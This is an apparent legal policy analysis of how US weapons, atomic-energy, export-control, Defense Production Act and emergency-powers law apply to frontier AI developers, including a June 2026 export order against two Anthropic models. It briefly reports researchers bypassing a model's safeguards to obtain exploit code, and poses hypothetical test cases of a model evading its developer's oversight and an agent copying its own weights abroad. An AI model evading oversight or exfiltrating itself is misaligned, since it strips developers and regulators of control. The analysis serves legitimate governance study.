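A developer's own test results could help prove that it knew what its model could do. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models frequently showed more biological expertise than human experts. A prosecutor must also prove that the developer knew what a user was planning.

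A conversation that the developer's staff had read would be much stronger evidence that the developer knew what a user planned. Suppose a novice tells the chatbot that he wants to kill people, and safety staff read the exchange but leave his account open while the model keeps helping him. The developer then knows his plan, and each further answer could violate section 842(p). An automated alert that nobody opened is a harder case, because a company's knowledge usually means what its employees know.

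This gives developers a reason not to read conversations. But under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that switched off monitoring because it expected to find a terrorist would therefore risk prosecution. The risk would be lower for a developer that had never built a monitoring system, even though its users might be more dangerous to the public.

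A developer's marketing could also be evidence of its intent. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. A frontier developer would not concede that, but a company that advertised an unsafeguarded model to would-be attackers might create similar evidence of intent.

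Congress can't easily fix the problem by removing the knowledge requirement from section 842(p). Senator Dianne Feinstein's original proposal covered anyone who knew the information would be used for a crime. The Justice Department recommended limiting this to people who knew that a particular recipient would use it that way, because the First Amendment generally protects truthful information that a person obtained lawfully, even if it is dangerous. Speech that forms part of a specific crime has much less protection. The Congressional Research Service cites cases in which courts rejected free speech defences from people who had helped an individual manufacture drugs or taught a group to make bombs for an expected riot. A chatbot's reply to one user is closer to those cases than a library book is, but the defendants knew whom they were helping and why.

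### Prosecutors without a supervising agency

The government can ask a civil court to stop conduct that violates the biological or chemical weapons statute before an attack occurs, and the U.S. Code's *Injunctions* (2021) extends this to preparation for a chemical weapons crime. The government can also seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each chemical weapons violation, which it must prove only on the balance of probabilities. LawAI suggests the government could argue that releasing a dangerous model amounts to knowing assistance or, for chemical weapons, preparation to assist. A developer would point to the lack of precedent and to Congress's statement in the 1990 biological weapons law that it did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research.

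These powers belong to prosecutors, who act when they suspect a crime. No agency receives developers' test results or inspects their safeguards under the weapons statutes. The Commerce Department licenses certain chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but LawAI notes that this licensing covers only the production and import of the chemicals, not tools that could help someone make a weapon.

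### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls information as well as materials. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

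Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because the Atomic Energy Act's definition applies as soon as the information exists, whoever produced it. Most other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976. The government classified his work, although he had used only public information.

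The Energy Department oversees this system and decides what information it can safely declassify. Zhang and Henderson say that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a model's developer if either suspected that the model was disclosing nuclear secrets. The attorney general can ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" violate the Act. Under the U.S. Code, a person who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. A person who communicates it with only reason to believe that it will be used that way can get ten years. Reason to believe is easier to prove than the knowledge that section 842(p) requires.

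A separate offence in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* covers current and former federal contractors, among others. A contractor commits it by knowingly giving Restricted Data to an unauthorised person while having reason to believe that the data is restricted. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove any expected harm to the United States. A developer that sells its models to a federal agency could count as a contractor, but the maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine, which would be negligible for a frontier developer.

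### The injunction against The Progressive

The best-known test of the born-secret doctrine began in 1979, when the government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and pieced together an explanation. The government accepted that the individual facts were public but argued that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together before. Judge Robert Warren, of the federal trial court in Wisconsin, granted a preliminary injunction that March.

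The magazine appealed. That September, a Madison newspaper published a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, containing similar information. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive published the article in November. The injunction had held for about six months, but it could not stop other people from working out the same secret. The appeals court never ruled on the doctrine, so Warren's decision binds no other judge.

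Zhang and Henderson infer from the case that a chatbot's answer could be Restricted Data even if it only combined public facts. They also note that Warren seemed to take the magazine's "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. A prosecutor could also cite developers' own warnings as evidence of "reason to believe". In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it believed models were substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

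LawAI is less confident that the government could prove "reason to believe" before any harm occurred. That doubt is reasonable for a general-purpose model, because the developer may not know what the model can work out until someone asks it, whereas the magazine's editors knew what was in their article. But the developer could no longer claim ignorance once a government tester had warned it about a specific model.

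### Whether weights are Restricted Data

If a user can make a model produce a bomb design, the model's weights might contain that design even though nobody could read it from them directly, much as an encrypted file contains a document. Zhang and Henderson suggest that published weights might therefore be born secret, because users can retrieve the information and developers can't reliably filter it. They think perhaps only the outputs would be secret when a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and filters the model's answers.

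This distinction makes sense as policy but is hard to find in the Act. The Act defines Restricted Data by its subject, so a bomb design is Restricted Data whether it is locked in a safe or printed in a magazine. Likewise, a filter shouldn't change what a model's weights contain.

Whether a model's weights contain Restricted Data may depend on whether the model memorised the design or worked it out. If a secret document got into the training data and the model can repeat it, the weights contain Restricted Data in a fairly ordinary sense. If the model derives a design over many steps, using calculations and software tools, the weights are more like a physicist's education than her notes. A physicist's knowledge doesn't become Restricted Data just because she could use it to design a bomb. A tester who sees only the answer often can't tell whether the model recalled the design or derived it.

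If a court decided that a model's weights were Restricted Data, the developer would struggle to stay in business. Creating or possessing Restricted Data is not in itself a crime, but the developer would have to keep the weights in facilities approved for nuclear secrets. Staff with access would need security clearances, which foreign nationals generally cannot get. The developer could not publish the weights, and even selling access to the model would be risky, because an answer to a customer might communicate Restricted Data.

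LawAI describes a less drastic approach. The Energy Department could declare by regulation that models failing certain safety criteria are likely to be capable of producing Restricted Data, and require permits for them under its existing system. However, the permit rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) exclude weapon design information from the categories available to permit holders. The department would have to rewrite the system to cover that information, and a court might object that Congress had never approved a licensing scheme for AI.

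### The First Amendment objection

A developer would argue that an order against publishing a model is a prior restraint, which blocks speech before anyone hears it. Courts very rarely allow one. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren thought the Progressive case was different because the article contained technical information, Congress had expressly authorised injunctions, and the possible harm was nuclear war.

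Supporters of controls also argue that weights aren't speech. LawAI sees a stronger case for restricting weights than for restricting other software, because weights tell a computer what to do and no human can read them. *Governing AI R&D* likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still considers limits on open release or on customers' access a form of prior restraint, and it calls secrecy orders for AI research a "classic" example. But it treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for such research controls.

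The government would have trouble arguing both that weights are Restricted Data and that they aren't speech. The first argument requires it to say that weights contain information about weapons, while for the second it would prefer to call them machinery that communicates nothing. A judge could accept that weights are both information and machinery, but would then have to decide how much speech protection they deserve, as courts did with encryption software.

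### The nuclear security agency and developers

In practice the government has relied on cooperation. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models in a secure environment in 2024. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued that October, told the Energy Department to develop ways to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks.

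These tests are awkward to run because a physicist with a security clearance who tells an engineer without one that the model's answer is correct has revealed a secret. When the agency helped Anthropic build a filter for nuclear conversations, it avoided this problem by giving the company a list of warning signs that engineers could use without seeing any weapon designs. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the filter distinguished dangerous conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. The filter works only while Anthropic runs the model.

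The NNSA also administers 10 CFR Part 810, the rules on assisting foreign nuclear work. Americans need the Energy Secretary's authorisation to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad. The rules cover transfers of technology as well as hands-on work, including some transfers to foreign nationals inside the United States. A general authorisation covers much civilian work with friendly countries, but companies must apply for permission to help other countries.

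A chatbot that gave non-public enrichment technology to an engineer in an unapproved country might be providing assistance covered by Part 810. The developer would reply that the rules exempt public information and that it trained the model on public text. This defence is weak because a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same point about biology under the export rules. But Part 810 mainly covers reactors and nuclear fuel, so it adds little protection against other catastrophic risks.

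### No equivalent for biology

US law has no born-secret category for biological information. The government can restrict the export of some unpublished biological information and attach conditions to research funding. Otherwise, describing a dangerous virus requires no permit, whether the description comes from a scientist or a model.

The main biological controls apply to organisms and toxins. Congress strengthened them in 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001. The select agent rules cover the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register before keeping one, and staff with access must pass a security check. These requirements don't apply to someone who only has a file about the same pathogen.

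The 2002 law also requires the Department of Health and Human Services to prevent criminals from getting access to listed agents. LawAI cites an argument that the department could use this requirement to make DNA synthesis companies check orders against a database of known dangerous pathogens. Such a rule could help in the pathogen case no matter where the novice got his instructions, because he would still need physical material.

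The nuclear system would be hard to copy in biology. Governments controlled most nuclear weapons research when Congress first made the information secret in 1946, but vaccine researchers around the world use and publish knowledge that could also help a terrorist. Secrecy can also interfere with safety testing. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that export rules already make it legally risky for developers to share some test results with foreign biosecurity experts, even those working in the United States.

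### The three test cases

In the pathogen case, the police could arrest the novice before anyone fell ill, but only if someone reported him, and no general federal law requires the developer to do so. Prosecutors could pursue the developer if its staff knew his plan and let the model keep helping. Otherwise, they would have to try an untested type of lawsuit to stop the release. The Atomic Energy Act would not apply because the danger is biological.

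None of these laws could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's agents were not helping anyone make a weapon or looking for nuclear secrets. Computer crime law is more relevant but has similar problems with intent.

The weapons crimes don't cover the internal-model case either, because evading a developer's oversight is not a weapons offence. The Atomic Energy Act would matter only if the model had also produced Restricted Data. The Energy Department could then demand records before any sale or release, and the attorney general could seek an order to stop the data from spreading, even to staff without clearances. But the department would first need a reason to suspect the model, and the order would protect the data but would not require the developer to regain control of the model.

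## Export controls and the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Weapons law mostly punishes people who know that someone is planning a crime. Export law does not require such knowledge, so the Commerce Department can use it to restrict a company that has done nothing wrong. The department restricted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in this way in June 2026, and two of the world's most capable AI models were offline within hours.

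### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department controls exports of weapons under a separate statute.

BIS publishes a list of controlled items, including advanced chips, and exporters check an item and its destination against the list to see whether they need a licence. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that an American item that isn't on the list can still need a licence because of who will receive it or what they will use it for.

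A company can export technology without sending it abroad. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a colleague from India, she has exported it to India. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

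BIS normally changes its licence requirements by publishing a rule. It can also use an is-informed letter to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for a specified export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule.

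An export triggers BIS's authority, so the agency doesn't have to wait for an injury or prove that the exporter broke any law. A company that wilfully ignores a licence requirement risks large fines, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to 20 years. Few federal powers are as strong before any harm has occurred, but the standard for using this one is mostly BIS's own judgement of what national security requires.

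### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government testing of new models. Mythos 5 was the more capable model, and only selected organisations could use it. Fable 5 was a version for the general public, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed their findings to the Treasury Secretary. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an administration official who said the government then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own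 security. That would be a reason for delay even if Anthropic fixed the safeguards at once.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes the letter, a copy of which Bloomberg obtained. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain the danger.

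The order left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic shut them down for everyone because it had no way to verify its users' nationality, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the safeguard bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replies that the technique revealed a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. In one case, however, Amazon's researchers also got Fable to write code showing how a flaw could be exploited.

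Outsiders can't settle this dispute on the public evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If accurate, this is awkward for Commerce, although strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw. Some observers suspected retaliation because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its exclusion from military work.

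On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. He let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. It had delayed a full launch at the government's request, without any export order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to the government choosing his customers.

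Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future model releases, according to Lutnick's letter as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often.

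### What Anthropic was exporting

The legal dispute is about whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner asks Fable a question and gets a reply. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's legal framework "facially plausible". He wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, and he thought the answer depended on whether the order covered the model's weights, dangerous outputs or any access to the running model.

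The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as controlled technology, because anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model. President Biden's Commerce Department added the weights of advanced models to its control list in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

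Even a valid control on weights would not have justified the worldwide order. The weights stay on servers when customers use a model online, so the only foreigners who receive them are employees with direct access. Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees might be researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

**Particular outputs.** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and it does not matter whether a person or a machine wrote it. If Fable gives a user in Russia unpublished instructions for making a controlled radar component, the answer could be an export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the developer would normally be the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to install. The developer could owe civil penalties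 even if the user tricked the model.

The Law Reform Institute, a research group, tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably be subject to the State Department's weapons export rules in at least one category, even though the testers hadn't tried to bypass any safeguards. The testers did not build anything to check that the information was correct, so the test is better evidence of a legal problem than of a military one.

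Developers would argue that their models only repeat public information, which the regulations exclude. That defence is as weak here as it is under the rules on foreign nuclear work, and a private chat with one user does not really count as publication.

The reading based on outputs has a stronger legal basis than the one based on access, but it fits Lutnick's letter poorly. He required a licence for the two models themselves and didn't name any dangerous output or any controlled item that an output would help someone make. To justify a total ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the relevant outputs, which the two sides disputed.

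The letter is easiest to read as a ban on access to the running model, but Commerce's legal argument is weakest on that reading. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software over the internet does not count as exporting it.

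Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though such reconstruction is possible, if laborious. The comparison is less convincing if distillation is easier. Even so, distillation is an odd justification for this order, since the government's reported worry was that Fable would help hackers, not that someone would copy it.

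In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted American technology. BIS had supported the bill. A judge wouldn't treat a pending bill as proof that BIS lacked this power, but it is hard to see why BIS wanted the bill if it already had the power.

### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, and neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Foreign intelligence services would want a model that is good at hacking, so the concern had some factual basis. But Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, including people in Canada and Britain.

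The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It has no list of countries, so it suits a worldwide order better. However, under section 4817, several departments are supposed to identify those technologies together. A challenger could question whether they had done so for Fable 5, which was then three days old.

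Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations exclude published software, which the Harvard Law Review essay considers a plausible defense. This would be hard to combine with the argument about release, because if users never received the model, Anthropic can hardly have published it.

A court might still have sided with the government. The 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so challengers are left to argue that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. Cremean, writing before the order, expected courts to uphold agencies' export decisions, but *Loper Bright* makes that less certain when the dispute is over the meaning of a word such as "export".

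On 23 June, Legion, which makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada, filed the only lawsuit against the order because it had lost access to Fable. It argued that no statute authorised the order and that Congress would have to clearly approve such a major power. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, before a judge had ruled (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026).

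The same thing could easily happen again. A ban of a few weeks can cost a developer a lot of money but will usually end before an appeals court can rule on it. The developer also has good reason to negotiate instead of suing, because it needs the same department's approval to get its model back online.

### Commerce's position after June

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their approval. A licence application from Anthropic would therefore have faced more review than the order did.

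Kessler also said BIS had not relied on a phone call from Amazon, and that assessing the risks of models was CAISI's job. CAISI has about 30 staff, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". After that answer, a developer would reasonably doubt that a request like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6 was voluntary.

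On 16 November, BIS released an interim rule on another kind of remote access. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives these companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of what frontier developers use. A foreign data centre may also need permission if it starts serving these companies after the chips have arrived (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

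BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the agency has authority for every part of the new rule, since the Remote Access Security Act still hasn't become law. The agency's position is still stronger here than it was against Anthropic. Foreigners could use Fable without its weights leaving the United States, but these chips have left the country, and BIS has long set conditions on how foreigners use exported goods.

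The November rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its published control on model weights, the part of a model that export law fits best. BIS has left open the possibility of sending further private letters about access.

### A test of nationality

People who think existing law is enough can point out that an order under a 2018 statute led to a frontier model going offline the same evening. Commerce didn't need a new agency or a vote in Congress, and within three weeks it had commitments, not required by any statute, about future models. The FTC, by comparison, took months to start demanding documents.

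People who want new legislation can point out that the order contained no safety standard. Other developers couldn't tell from it how well their own safeguards had to resist bypasses. Anthropic warned that banning every model with a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases. The company supports letting the government block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

The order also restricted access by nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous a person is. Its terms allowed an American planning to attack a hospital's computers to use Fable, but not a Canadian repairing them. Both lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. If developers start verifying nationality to keep their American customers, a similar order will protect the public less.

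Commerce could partly fix the lack of a standard without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the dangerous capabilities and use a temporary category in its existing list to publish a control on every model that has them. Developers would then know the threshold in advance. But a licence requirement would still apply only to exports, so it could not set safety conditions for an American developer serving American users.

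### The three test cases

In the pathogen case, Commerce could act before anyone fell ill. CAISI has voluntary agreements to test new models from five large developers, so the department might learn of the danger before release. The export regulations' controls on biological weapons would also be a better basis for a letter than military intelligence. But if the novice is American, the letter would stop him only if the developer again shut the model down for everyone. Even a shutdown would not stop him once he had downloaded the weights.

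Export controls would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was testing its agents on its own systems and wasn't providing the model to a foreign customer. If an agent had copied its own weights to a server abroad, that could have been an illegal export, but a licence requirement can't prevent an unmonitored agent from doing this.

Export law does apply to the internal-model case, because giving foreign employees access to the weights can be a deemed export even if the company never sells the model. Commerce could require a licence for that access, as it did with Anthropic's staff in June. Just Security recommends that developers log all internal use of their models to manage this risk, and those logs might also help investigators see how a model had evaded oversight. But Commerce would first have to learn of the model, and no export rule requires staff to report that a model is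 evading their oversight. Even then, Commerce's letter would only block foreign employees' access. Their American colleagues could keep using the model to build its successor, possibly without some of the researchers best able to work out what had gone wrong.

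## The Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers and government purchasing

Export controls apply only when a foreigner receives something from a developer. The Defense Production Act, the Korean War statute behind Biden's 2023 reporting requirement, also applies to an American company that deals only with Americans. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, and Title I lets it decide whose orders they fill first.

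### The 2023 reporting requirement

Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and inspect a company's records and premises, when he considers this necessary to administer the Act. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government can use this power without a sale, an export or an injury, so it can ask about a model that is still in training.

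Biden's October 2023 executive order used the power on developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security. Its examples of the danger were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These closely match the pathogen, break-in and internal-model cases.

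According to LawAI, developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, who held the model's weights and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for most models, and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

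In September 2024, BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, proposed a permanent regulation that would have required companies to notify it every quarter if they planned, within six months, to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring a fast-networked computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

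BIS would then have sent the company questions about its training plans, security, model weights and red-team results, with 30 days to answer. But the proposal set no safety standard, so a developer could have reported that its model had helped testers design a pathogen and still released the model the next day.

Republican officials and technology lobbyists doubted that the Act authorised these demands. Some argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. LawAI finds this argument legally dubious, and the reporting requirement restricted nothing anyway. It is more troubled that developers had to keep reporting indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys had recorded an industry's condition at a single point in time. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on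 business owners. His remark doesn't bind a court, but it shows how unusual Biden's use of the power was.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the regulation. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says that his administration ended mandatory reporting and in June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of the most advanced models before release. Commerce could bring back mandatory reporting without a new statute if section 705 is still in force.

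### Whether the Act has lapsed

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that it lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 and then extended it again. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gives the latest expiry date as 30 September 2026.

It is unclear whether the Act lapsed on that date. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* reports that a stopgap law signed on 2 September extended various expiring programmes until 11 December, but the article names only one, a fee for regulating chemicals. If the stopgap law also covers the Defense Production Act, Commerce can use section 705 until 11 December; otherwise, that power ended on 30 September.

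A few provisions of the Defense Production Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One of them, section 708, lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust lawsuits. LawAI suggests that developers could use it to agree on safety standards or to limit the growth of their training runs. But the government can't use section 708 to force a company to join an agreement.

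A House bill would extend the rest of the Act to 2031 and allow the president to use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. As of August, the Senate had no companion bill.

### Directing production

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government can make a company fill its orders before anyone else's. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it used this power to get masks and ventilators sooner. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, though no president has done so since the Cold War.

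LawAI describes how the government might use Title I of the Defense Production Act as a partial licensing system. It could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met safety requirements, or order developers that didn't meet them to prioritize other work over training dangerous models. LawAI considers this unlikely because it would be a far more aggressive use of Title I than any before.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips could meet this test. A finished model is harder to call scarce, since its developer can copy it at almost no cost.

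### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American economic sanctions. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A dangerous model that Americans build and use at home would not normally qualify. The president might find a foreign threat in a hostile government's attempts to steal the model's weights, but an order on that basis would address theft, and the model could be just as dangerous when used by its developer.

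IEEPA might cover foreigners' access to a model more easily than export law does. Harvard Law Review points out that sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. But IEEPA has an exception for "informational materials", such as books, films and news reports. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exception in blocking the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Legion, the legal software company that sued over the June 2026 export order, argued that AI models qualify too. The Treasury reads the exception as covering only material that already exists, so it is more likely to cover published weights than answers a chatbot has yet to write.

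On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The president can still block transactions, so the ruling would not by itself prevent him from restricting foreign access to a model. However, three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, and a developer would cite their reasoning against any attempt to base an AI licensing system on a statute about foreign emergencies.

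In January 2024 Commerce proposed using IEEPA to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Trump had ordered such checks on the last full day of his first term, in January 2021, to counter foreign hackers. Biden's AI order added a requirement that providers report foreign customers' training runs that could produce large models useful for cyberattacks. Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office. The rule would have covered some foreign developers, but not American developers renting the same machines.

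### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government could add safety terms to its contracts with developers, but in early 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a customer to demand fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

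Anthropic refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether he legally could have. Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's usual terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were part of its usual terms. It would have had more trouble arguing that an unrestricted Claude was a different product that it didn't supply, because the limits existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

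The formal designation of 3 March relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each in a separate court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the Pentagon on the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and it does not let the secretary ban contractors' unrelated business. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

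Lin found the Pentagon's behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential days before he called it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to the company about a new contract, "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

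On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product. The majority decided that the statute doesn't require the supplier to have hostile intent. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

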